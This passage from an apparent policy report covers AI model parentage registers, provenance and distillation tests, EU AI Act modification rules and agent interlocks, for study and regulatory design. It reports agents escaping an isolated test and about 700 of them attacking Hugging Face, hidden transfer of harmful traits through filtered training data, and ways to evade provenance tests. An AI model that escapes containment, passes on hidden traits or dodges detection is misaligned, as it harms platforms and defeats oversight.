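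Laufer and colleagues could count only the links that people had declared, and most models have no declared parent. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% had one. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports 568,496 out of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, put the share at 25.8% of 2,751,212 models in March 2026. Parentage data was missing for 54.3% of the most-downloaded fifth of models, compared with more than 88% of rarely downloaded models.

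A model trained from scratch has no parent, so its field is correctly left empty. But according to Lan and colleagues, only 0.4% of the models on the site are base models, so nearly every model with an empty field should have a parent.

Missing records also compound over generations. If each developer had a 30% chance of naming the parent model, independently of the others, an investigator could trace a model back through three generations only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). In practice, careful developers probably build on each other's work, so some lineages will be complete and many others will be blank from the start.

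It is less clear how often a declared parent is wrong. Lan and colleagues report that uploaders frequently copy entries from other models or edit them in ways that break the line of descent. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) sampled 80 adapters from search results for two model families, and only six passed a check for use with the base model. Some of the others changed almost nothing, and some belonged to a different version of the base, where they may work well. The 92.5% failure rate is therefore not a rate of false declarations, but it does suggest that a family name is too vague for a register. An entry should give the exact version or, better, the hash of the parent's file.

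Even the labels of well-known research models can be wrong. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test for traces of the order in which a model was trained on its data. The name of one model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, indicates that its developers removed duplicate texts from the training data. But the test found no significant match with the deduplicated data and an overwhelming match with the version that still had duplicates (*p* = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰). The researchers concluded that somebody had probably mislabelled the model.

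Other information gets lost even when the parent is recorded correctly. Laufer and colleagues found that a child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's. The licence had changed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, mostly to a more permissive one, and sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. A register would do better to link to the parent's entry than to ask the child's developer to restate it.

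### Bills of materials

Software companies have a similar problem, which they partly address with a bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. The tools that install those components track most of them automatically. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) want equivalent lists for AI, covering a model's origins and licences. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, they studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face, where uploaders had left more than half of the licence and reuse-method fields empty.

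Their program infers the missing facts from a model's tags and its configuration file, which the usual software needs to load the model. This raised the number of lines of descent with a traceable method of reuse from 31,795 to 131,788. But the program infers how a child was made from its declared parent without checking that the declaration is true.

Hadfield and colleagues' agent profile includes a list of the agent's models, part of what they call an "agent bill of materials". These lists are enough to find every agent that runs directly on a faulty model. If an agent runs on a fine-tuned descendant of that model, its list helps only if the descendant's entry identifies the parent model.

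### Testing the weights

When both models' weights are available, an investigator can look for evidence that the models share a starting point. Training begins with random weights, so the numbering of the units in each layer is arbitrary, and fine-tuning doesn't change it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are related, unit 1 mostly matches unit 1, unit 2 matches unit 2, and so on. If they are unrelated, every order of matches is equally likely, so the investigator can calculate how often the numbering would agree this closely by chance.

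They tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. Public documentation showed that 69 of the pairs were related, and the test detected all of them. One of the models, Llemma, had further training equal to 37.5% of the training of its ancestor, Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2. It gave no false alarm on two models that the team had trained on the same data, starting from different random weights.

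A cheat can defeat this version by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its output. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust version that compares two sets of weights that a cheat would have to shuffle in the same way. It still detected every related pair they tried, even after they retrained individual layers from scratch, but its probabilities are no longer exact.

Knowing that two models are related doesn't show which is the parent, or whether either is, since two models made from the same base are also related. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes ways to arrange related models into a family tree. Two of its methods picked the right parent 74% and 84% of the time when they were given the true original model, and 71% and 78% of the time when they had to estimate which model that was.

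Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool for quick checks. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical model instead of the full 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with a library of 37 base models. In a test with eight candidate parents, it picked the right parent for all 13 scored models and gave no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. But it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

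They built it partly because of a commercial dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models score roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. The group's analysis then disappeared from the web, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat it. A registrar with access to both sets of weights could run the comparison itself.

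### Testing without the weights

Many commercial models run only on their owners' computers, so outsiders can't inspect the weights and have to rely on the answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models short pieces of text that were hard to continue predictably, and compared the next token, a word or part of a word. For a suspect *g* and a possible parent *f*, they calculated the share of *T* prompts on which the two agreed:

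$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\right]$$

Agreement alone proves little, because unrelated models often agree too. The researchers therefore named *f* as the parent only if it agreed with the suspect model significantly more often than every other comparison model did. In tests on over 600 models, with 3,000 prompts each, 90% to 95% of the parents they named were correct, and they found 80% to 90% of the true parents. The results depend heavily on the choice of comparison models. With only four, picked at random, the share of named parents that were correct fell to 55% among general-purpose models and below 10% in a more varied collection.

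*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model was made from another by looking for copied mistakes. The test uses 40 multiple-choice questions on which the possible parent consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. In one example, a child gave the parent's answer on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10. Among 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, the test detected 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs.

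At the same false alarm rate, Nikolić and colleagues' method detected only 19.4%. Much of that gap arose because Zhang and colleagues often formatted the questions differently for the parent and the child. When the format was the same for both, Zhang and colleagues' test detected 89.8% and the best competing method detected 81.6%.

A model's origin is easier to identify with more access to the model. The method in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used the probabilities behind each model's outputs and found the right parent for all 22 models in its test. The method in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) used single-token answers and put models in the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

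Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to evade the test, as do Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues take most of their questions from a public exam for AI models, so a developer with something to hide could train its model to answer that exam differently. They suggest using private questions.

Distillation is harder to establish. The usual approach, as in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025), is to compare the student's outputs with those of several possible teachers and pick the best match. This can work only if the true teacher is among them. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) reports 100% accuracy, but in a small controlled test. Clean test cases are also hard to find, because most leading models may already have learned from one another's outputs. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) therefore uses 19 students selected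 from those trained for the study.

The teacher's owner can help by watermarking its outputs, which means giving its word choices a slight statistical pattern that a student picks up. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports tests on students with 24 architectures. Under conditions that made detection difficult, the test still flagged every student of a teacher with the simplest watermark, but only about half of the students when the pattern depended on a longer run of words. The owner has to add the watermark before anyone copies the outputs.

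### Why a good test can give mostly false alarms

A test that does well on a benchmark can do badly across a whole register. Suppose a registrar compares 100,000 pairs of models, of which 100 are truly related, and uses a test that detects 90% of related pairs and gives a false alarm on 1% of the rest:

$$0.90 \times 100 = 90 \text{ true hits}, \qquad 0.01 \times 99{,}900 = 999 \text{ false alarms}$$

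The registrar now has 1,089 flagged pairs, of which only about one in twelve is related. At a similar error rate, about 93% of the pairs flagged in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark would be related. The share is lower in the register because related pairs are much rarer there than in the benchmark, where they made up 98 of the 770 pairs.

The registrar would have to reduce the 999 false alarms to 10, or about one in 10,000 unrelated pairs, for 90% of its accusations to be right. Small studies can't show that a test is that good. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false alarms in 107 pairs, but the true rate could still be nearly 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 unrelated pairs without an error.

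Zhu and colleagues' first test avoids this problem because it gives exact probabilities, provided that its assumptions about ordinary training hold. The registrar could require a probability of coincidence below one in a billion and still detect closely related models, since several related pairs in the study had probabilities below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

If the weights aren't available, the registrar can run another test on the 1,089 suspicious pairs. If that test has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, 81 true hits and 10 false alarms would remain, so 89% of the remaining accusations would be right. But the mistakes may well be related, since two medical models with similar training data could cause false alarms on both tests. A different kind of evidence, such as the developer's training logs, is therefore a better follow-up. Zhang and colleagues also warn against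 using their score as the sole basis for an accusation.

A flagged pair is much more likely to be a true match when somebody already had a specific reason to suspect it. If half of such complaints are true, a test that detects 90% of true matches and wrongly flags 1% of other pairs will be right about 99% of the time when it flags a pair. These tests are therefore more useful for checking a complaint than for searching a whole register.

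### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Parentage matters for safety partly because a model can pick up traits from its parent that nobody can see in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write thousands of number sequences. They filtered out everything except numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

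They repeated the experiment with a model that gave hostile and harmful answers in ordinary conversation because it had been fine-tuned on insecure code. They had this model write numbers and removed any with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to harmless questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students trained on a normal model's numbers.

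The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. A short calculation shows why the shared start matters. Suppose both begin with the same weights, and a small change Δ_T gives the teacher its trait. Let *J* describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, so that the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ_T. One small training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

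$$\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change and usually moves in its direction, whatever the training data is about. A student that started from different weights would have a different *J*, and the guarantee would not hold. The calculation covers only one small step, and real training takes many, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

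They are also artificial, since few people train chatbots on lists of numbers, and they don't show how often this happens in commercial training. Still, they are a good reason for a distilled model's entry to name both its teacher and its base. If the two share a base and the teacher is found to be faulty, reading the training data won't show whether the student is faulty too, so someone has to test the student itself. The same applies when an agent writes training examples for a copy of its own model, which agents can easily do.

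### The EU's one-third test

EU guidelines contain a test for when a modified model counts as a new one, although its purpose is to allocate duties and not to record descent. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. Someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if

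$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

where *C* is the number of operations used in training. A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of 10²⁵ for models in the Act's class with "systemic risk", and a third of 10²³ for other models. Even above the threshold, the new provider's documentation has to cover only the modification.

Suppose the original model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold for modifications is then a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³.

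| Descendant | Operations | Share of original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge of two fine-tuned versions, or a quantized copy | Very few | Close to 0% | No |
| The retailer's hiring tool, trained on 50 million tokens | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0003% | No |
| Version with 1 trillion more tokens of training | 4.8 × 10²² | 7% | No |
| Version with 6 trillion more tokens of training | 2.9 × 10²³ | 40% | Yes |

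The hiring tool falls short by a factor of 100,000. If its use requires an entry in the EU database, that entry still won't name the models the tool was made from.

Several modifications can also add up to more than a third of the original model's training without any one developer exceeding a third. The further training that turned Llama 2 into Llemma came to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training, but two teams each did part of it. Meta used about 500 billion tokens, or 25%, to make Code Llama from Llama 2, and another team did the rest to make Llemma from Code Llama. These 2023 models are too small to count as general-purpose under the guidelines, but the same could happen with larger ones.

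The threshold is reasonable for deciding who must supply a provider's full documentation, since demanding it for every small fine-tune would be wasteful, but it is a poor guide to which models need a parentage record. The owl experiment shows that a little training can change behaviour noticeably, and a lightly fine-tuned model is also the most likely to keep its parent's faults. Naming a parent takes one line, so a register could require it for every model it lists, however small the modification.

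### Crossed crops and merged models

The EU already requires something like this for genetically modified crops. Under rules from 2003 and 2004, each authorised modification has a unique code. The code for MON 810, an insect-resistant maize from Monsanto, is MON-ØØ81Ø-6. "MON" identifies the company, the middle part identifies the modification, and the last digit helps catch typing errors. That digit comes from adding the letters' positions in the alphabet to the other digits (13 + 15 + 14 + 8 + 1 = 51), then adding the digits of the result (5 + 1 = 6).

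When breeders cross MON 810 with NK603, a maize that tolerates a weedkiller, the cross has the code MON-ØØ6Ø3-6 × MON-ØØ81Ø-6, which identifies both parents. Companies that sell such seed or grain must give the buyer the codes in writing and keep records for five years. A company applying for authorisation must also supply a laboratory method for detecting the modification, and an EU reference laboratory checks the method. The cross inherits the inserted DNA, so the parents' tests still work on it and the laboratory doesn't need to rely on the paperwork.

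A merged AI model is the closest equivalent. Its entry could join the parents' codes and add the proportions, and an investigator with the weights could check both. The comparison doesn't hold for other descendants. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout the file instead of inserting something at a known place, and a distilled student model contains none of its teacher's weights. A dishonest owner can disguise a model in an afternoon without affecting how well it works.

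Breeders also need whole growing seasons to produce a cross, while Hugging Face was gaining more than 100,000 models a month, according to Horwitz and colleagues. Joined codes would become unwieldy for a family 40 generations deep, so a model's entry should name only its immediate parents and link to their entries.

Crop developers also need permission to sell their products, so they have a strong reason to supply the codes and the tests. Uploaders to Hugging Face lose nothing by leaving the parent field empty. But a register could borrow the detection method without requiring permission, by asking each developer of a base model to deposit a set of questions that help identify its descendants. Zhang and colleagues needed about four and a half minutes to build such a set for a model, and 38 seconds to check a suspected descendant against it. The registrar would have to keep the questions secret.

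## Keeping entries correct as systems and rules change

An entry that is correct when filed can be wrong a month later. Suppose the invented firm registers its applicant ranker in March. In April it replaces the underlying model, in May it adds a tool that analyses video interviews, and in June it sells the product to a rival. Unless someone updates the entry, by July it will name the wrong owner and omit the video tool, the feature most likely to worry an applicant.

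An entry can also go out of date when the system stays the same. If legislators add a use to the EU's list of sensitive uses, some products that didn't need an entry before will need one.

Changes to a system and changes to the law call for different remedies because different people find out first. Only the firm knows at first that it has changed the model, so it has to tell the registrar or let the registrar check. A change in the law is public, so the registrar can search for every product it affects, but only if entries record the facts ("ranks job applicants") separately from the legal conclusion ("exempt"). If an entry records only the conclusion, the firm has to work out the product's legal status again.

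A register needs to keep old versions of its entries. Blycha and colleagues note that a legal record needs two dates, the date on which a rule applied to an act and the date on which someone checked the rule, which determines the version then in force. Suppose an agent sells a policy on 10 June, and on 1 July parliament prohibits such sales with effect from 1 June. A register that overwrote its entries could not show that the sale was lawful when the agent checked it and became unlawful later.

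### What prompts an update

| Trigger | What it catches best | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report changes | New owners and new purposes, which no program can measure | People forget, or decide that the change was too small |
| Fixed renewal date | Abandoned entries | Everything that changes between renewals |
| Credential that expires unless renewed | Agents that nobody looks after any more | The holder can renew without checking anything |
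| Automatic check of the running system | A new model, tool or instruction | It shows that something changed, but not whether it matters |

How often a fixed renewal has to happen depends on how fast the thing changes. If a system changes at random λ times a year, and someone corrects its entry every *T* years, the entry is right for this share of the time:

$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

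A company that changes its address once every ten years and renews its registration annually has a correct address on file about 95% of the time. With the same annual renewal, an agent that changes once a month has a correct entry about 8% of the time. Renewing monthly raises that to 63%, and checking daily raises it to 98%.

Daily checks have to be automatic. A program can compute a hash of the model file, the instructions and the list of tools, and compare it with the one in the entry. Someone has to decide what goes into the hash. If it includes the agent's memory, the hash changes with every conversation and the check keeps failing. But an agent can learn to behave quite differently and still pass every check if its memory is left out. A firm that rents its model from another company has no model file to hash, so it has to rely on that company to say which version is running.

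A registry needs more than one trigger for updating its entries. Reporting works well for changes in ownership and purpose, automatic checks for changes to the model and tools, and expiry dates for anything that has been overlooked.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their database entries up to date, but it sets no deadline. After a "substantial modification", a system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, even if it stays with the same customer. The amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduce defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

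A change can require a firm to update its entry but not assess the system, or the reverse. A new phone number requires an update but no assessment. Replacing the model may require an assessment, but the entry has no field for the model, so the firm could leave nearly every field unchanged.

The Act rarely requires renewal on a fixed schedule. Certificates from outside assessors last at most four years for the uses in Annex III, but providers of most of those systems, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance and have no certificate to renew.

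The definition of a substantial modification works well for big, deliberate changes. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a Brussels think tank that had support or input from Apple, Microsoft and others, Schnurr (2026) describes a retailer that buys a tool to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge its own staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis. These changes are probably a substantial modification unless the original assessment anticipated them all.

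Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the tool each year on the latest twelve months of applications, which could shift the results for some groups. It might lower the shortlist cut-off in the settings, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code. The vendor might also replace the model with a newer one. Schnurr treats all of these as open questions, and the Commission is still writing guidelines. Replacing the model looks the most serious, because it could change the tool's accuracy for everyone.

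A company can also choose its method to try to avoid reassessment. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a company could steer a model with carefully chosen prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it has not really modified the system, even if the effect is the same. The argument should fail, since the definition depends on compliance and purpose and does not mention technique. But the change may go undisputed because a new prompt is easier to miss than a new model.

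Even a repair can count as a change that bears on assessment. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists new risk controls and alert thresholds among such changes, so a provider may hesitate to fix a fault if the fix could trigger a full review.

### Systems that keep learning

The definition compares a changed system with the one that the provider assessed, but a system that learns as it runs has no fixed version to compare. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) illustrates this with software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the software every night for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes without the provider's oversight. Accuracy holds steady and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many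 clinicians disagree.

Ferrario argues that a system stays the same if it keeps the same function, the same list of requirements for working properly, and the same overall score against them. By that test, the triage software is now a new system unless the provider had planned for the changes. The test is useful because it makes the provider write down the requirements. The overall score is less convincing because it combines many requirements into one number, which may not change if the software improves for younger patients and gets worse for older ones.

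Twelve institutions in the country have licences for the software. If engineers at one hospital have altered their copy, a single product entry no longer describes all twelve. The altered copy needs its own entry, or at least a note on the shared one.

The definition is even harder to apply to agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the Act tacitly assumes that a system's boundaries are clear at release and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. However, an agent may start using a new tool at any time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that adaptation the provider anticipated is not a substantial modification, while continued learning after release may be. It adds that substantial modification is "unmeasurable by design" without a defined limit on what the running agent's state may become.

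General assistants often have no assessment to compare changes against. Schnurr considers a company-wide chatbot that starts contributing to hiring decisions after its provider adds planning and outside tools, although nobody deployed it for hiring. The agent's own behaviour has changed its purpose, but the Act's rule on changed purposes assumes that a person chose the new one.

### Approving changes before they happen

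Regulators can avoid reviewing every update by approving planned updates in advance. US medical-device law allows this through a "predetermined change control plan". Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear most devices that pose any real risk before they are sold, has had explicit legal power to approve such a plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

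Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new brands of scanner. The protocol might require a test on 2,000 images not used to train the software, and block release if the software finds fewer than 94% of tumours or does noticeably worse for any age group. The company could release ten such updates in a year, but it would have to go back to the FDA if it wanted the software to diagnose pneumonia as well.

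The EU has a similar rule. For high-risk systems that continue to learn, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider planned it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The main difference is that an FDA reviewer examines the plan before sale, whereas the provider of a hiring tool in the EU assesses its own. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A provider could therefore write a plan so broad that it covers almost any change, and authorities would see it only if they asked.

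*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) applies the EU rule to a credit-decision agent that changes itself. The agent may alter only its harness, the software around the model, and every proposed change must pass a gate before taking effect. The gate logs what it admits and rejects, with each record linked to the previous one by a hash, and the researchers verified 90 of these logs. The logs give an examiner a reliable history of the changes, but they do not show that the changes were fair, because the test data had no information on protected characteristics such as sex or ethnicity and the design has no way to monitor bias.

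Each plan also covers only one system. In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses software from four vendors in sequence. System A estimates the risk of an operation, and its score affects the anaesthetic advice from system B and the alarm thresholds in system C. A's vendor releases an update, within its approved plan, that makes A more accurate for elderly patients. But B's and C's vendors tested their products on the old scores, so C may now miss a patient who is getting worse, even though C itself has not changed. If B's and C's register entries listed A as a data source, their vendors could get notice of the update.

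A register entry with an approved plan can stay valid through many updates, but it should still show which version is running. Otherwise, someone investigating an accident would know every change the firm was allowed to make, but not which ones it had made by then.

### Binding an agent to its entry

Blycha and colleagues' Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November 2026, is meant to stop the agent from acting under an entry that no longer fits, which is stricter than asking people to update the entry when the agent changes.

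At registration, software records a cryptographic commitment to the agent's identity and state. In simplified form this is a hash:

$$c = H(\text{model},\ \text{instructions},\ \text{tools})$$

The "legal interlock", the software that checks each act against the law, first recomputes *c*. If the result matches, it checks the act's legality and then allows the act, blocks it, sends it to a responsible person or forwards it to the system that holds the agent's full legal record. Suppose the provider of the Leeds man's booking agent changes its model overnight without updating the entry. When the agent tries to book a flight in the morning, the hashes differ and the booking does not go through. Unauthorised learning by the agent is also grounds for revoking its credential.

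Neglecting an ordinary register saves a company a little time, but neglecting this one leaves it with agents that don't work. The drawback is that one forgotten update could halt a million customers' agents at once, so the commitment would have to change at exactly the same time as the model.

**The state has to be definable.** The hash raises the same question about memory as any other automatic check. Blycha and colleagues propose that each credential show whether the model's state is fixed, versioned or only attested by its provider, so that a bank could insist on the strictest. This is a sensible compromise, but they leave the details to a later paper, and for many rented models the bank would be relying on the provider's word.

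The scheme also works only if software can find the current law. Australia's federal register has a free interface that supplies an act as it stood on a given date. Singapore's statute website displays past versions but has no published interface and does not hold the authoritative text. Most official registers send no machine-readable notice when a law changes. An amendment may also take effect before the register publishes it, and until then the interlock would apply the old rule and accurately record that it had done so.

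For a clause that nobody can turn into code, such as "act in good faith", the parties can name a person or another model as evaluator. They can also pair the clause with a rigid rule. In the paper's example, an agent must call home five times a day for instructions on how many cinema tickets to buy, and buy none if nobody answers. A program can enforce this rule perfectly, but following it does not prove good faith. The paper acknowledges that poor drafting can cause more harm than it prevents.

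The interlock can learn from the responsible person's decisions to tighten its limits, but it needs that person's approval to loosen them. This is a neat way to let a control change without constant review, and it suits an agent that spends money. It suits an agent that grants disability benefits much less, because the harm in that case is wrongly refusing someone.

Finally, the interlock has to be honest. The authors acknowledge that a compromised one could forge or suppress its own records.

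A simulation comparing AULA with existing controls is under way at a supercomputing centre, but the paper gives no results. It cites two Australian studies of a related idea, a layer of fixed rules around an advisory chatbot. In one, the layer narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates of ten models from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9, so rules outside a model can make different models behave more alike. But the researchers worked from a single snapshot of their approved sources. They did not test what happened when an entry expired, a policy changed or someone replaced the model, which are the events AULA is designed to handle.

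### How one change spreads

Suppose a developer changes a base model that has 1,000 derived models, and ten agents use each of those. If every descendant needs a review, the change sets off

$$1{,}000 + (1{,}000 \times 10) = 11{,}000 \text{ reviews}$$

At one hour each, 11,000 reviews would take one person more than six years. If the developer updates the base model monthly, the total is 132,000 reviews a year.

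Often, far fewer than 11,000 derived models are affected. A derived model that is a separate copy keeps its old weights when the developer releases a new base, so it doesn't change. All 11,000 are affected when they are adapters running on a base that the developer hosts and replaces for everyone. A fault in the old base could also affect all 11,000, since any copy may have inherited it.

Reviewing in stages also reduces the number of reviews. The registrar could notify all 11,000 owners automatically, which takes almost no effort, but at first ask for tests of only the 1,000 models. If 50 have the fault, their 500 agents also need a review, for a total of 1,500. This would miss an agent that fails even though its model passes, for instance because its instructions relied on a quirk of the old model, so agents in high-stakes uses should be tested without waiting for the model results.

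All of this depends on accurate parentage records. If each link is right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, a chain of five links is wholly right with probability

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

If each link is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, nearly one in four five-link chains contains a mistake. Only about 13% of 40-link chains, which match the depth of the longest families on Hugging Face, would be entirely correct. To get five-link chains right 95% of the time, each link has to be right about 99% of the time.

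In the example above, a warning crosses one link to reach a derived model and two to reach an agent. If 95% of the links are correct, the warning misses 50 of the models and about 975 of the 10,000 agents. Some of the wrong links also point to unrelated systems, whose owners get a warning they don't need.

A correct record of which model another was made from stays correct, because that history doesn't change, but the model an agent runs on can change any day. A registrar with little money should therefore check parentage carefully once, when the entry is new, and spend the rest of its budget on repeated automatic checks of which models agents are running on.

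### Domain names and company codes

People who register domain names have had to supply their names and contact details for decades, and for most of that time the records were public. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2005 that 8.65% of names under .com, .org and .net had contact details that were plainly false or incomplete. It reported 45 of the faulty records through the official complaints system. A month later, the owners had corrected 11, and 33 were unchanged.

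That study counted only obvious errors, such as a phone number of (999) 999-9999. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, applied a stricter test in a 2010 study for ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. NORC checked whether the address existed, whether the named person was connected to it, and whether that person confirmed owning the domain. Only 23% of records passed all three checks, although many of the others were accurate enough to reach someone.

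Owners were paying renewal fees throughout this period. Verisign, which runs .com and .net, typically reports that customers renew about three quarters of the names that come up for renewal, so the fee helps clear out names that nobody wants. It does little for accuracy, because someone who registered under a false name can renew just by paying. Since 2003, companies that sell domain names have also had to send owners a yearly reminder to correct their details, and NORC's result came after several years of those reminders.

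Checks did more to improve accuracy. From 2013 a new contract required sellers to verify an owner's email address or phone number, and to suspend the domain name or check by hand if the owner did not respond within 15 days. By 2018 about 98% of records had at least one working email address or phone number, according to ICANN's own survey. That is a much easier test than NORC's, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much accuracy improved, and a working email address does not prove that the owner's name is real. In the first half of 2014 sellers reported suspending more than 800,000 domain names under the checks, including some whose honest owners had ignored an unfamiliar email.

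When the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, ICANN let sellers hide owners' details. Interisle Consulting Group reported in 2021 that the public could no longer identify the owners of 86.5% of names, compared with 24% before. It estimated that sellers were hiding perhaps five times as much as the law required, because many hid companies' details as well as individuals'. ICANN also suspended its accuracy survey, and outsiders who used to spot false details could no longer see them, though the law did not make the hidden records less accurate. A 2022 EU cybersecurity law requires member states to make registries and sellers verify owners' details and publish those that are not personal data. A register of agents could start from that arrangement, with companies' details public and private owners' names available only to those with a legal reason to see them.

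The Legal Entity Identifier is a 20-character code that identifies companies and other organisations in financial markets. An issuer checks the applicant's details against a source such as the national company register. The company must pay to renew the entry every year, and the issuer then checks it again. If the company doesn't renew, the entry stays public with the status "lapsed".

Many companies don't renew. In recent years roughly a third of entries have been lapsed, according to GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the system. GLEIF's data quality score is still usually above 99%, because it mainly measures whether entries follow the rules for format and consistency, and an entry with an outdated address can follow those rules. A lapsed entry hasn't been checked recently, but it may be correct, since most companies don't move in a given year.

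The yearly fee pays for the check, but it also gives companies a reason to skip the check. In January 2018, EU rules began requiring a company to have a code before an investment firm could trade for it, and registrations surged. A company that traded only once had little reason to pay again the next year. A company's reason to renew depends largely on what happens if its code lapses. Under EU reporting rules for derivatives, the company that files a report needs a current code of its own, but it may identify the other party by a lapsed one.

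For agents, a yearly paid check of this kind would suit the owner's name and contact details, which change slowly. It would need a consequence that the owner notices, such as a credential that stops working. It would be far too slow for the model and tools, whose entries would be wrong most of the time.

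## Getting systems registered and finding those that are not

Reminders, renewals and automatic checks can keep an entry correct only if somebody has filed it. The main objection to registering AI systems is that the register will list the systems that least need watching, because a travel company will register its booking agent but a gang that uses agents to defraud pensioners won't.

The objection is right about the gang, but honest operators can also do considerable harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, they had escaped from a supposedly isolated test, and about 700 of them carried out the attack. Registration would not have stopped them, but OpenAI is the kind of company that would register its systems, and a good deal of the harm from agents will come from such companies' mistakes.

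A register could also help investigators find the gang if being unregistered were suspicious. That depends on how many honest operators register. Suppose a million people and companies run agents, 1,000 of them are criminals, and 900 of the criminals do not register.

| Honest operators who register | Honest operators missing | Criminals missing | Share of missing operators who are criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
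| 50% | 499,500 | 900 | 1 in 556 |
| 99% | 9,990 | 900 | 1 in 12 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 900 | Almost 1 in 2 |

At 50% registration, an investigator can learn almost nothing from a missing entry. Supporters of registration reply that if unregistered systems can't get something they need, honest operators will register and some dishonest ones will struggle. The company codes used in financial markets support this, since registrations surged when EU rules stopped investment firms from trading for companies without one. Two American registers offer a contrast, because owners lose nothing by not registering.

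### Drones that don't broadcast

In December 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register. Registration cost $5. Owners who failed to register risked up to three years in prison, according to *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation.

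John Taylor, a hobbyist near Washington, sued the FAA over its rule requiring model aircraft hobbyists to register. In *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule for hobbyists in May 2017 because a 2012 law barred the agency from making any rule about model aircraft. Congress restored the rule that December, in a clause that Rupprecht Law, an aviation law firm, quotes. The FAA had stretched its existing powers to cover a new kind of machine, and an agency that tried to register AI agents under an old consumer or telecoms law would also risk having its rule struck down.

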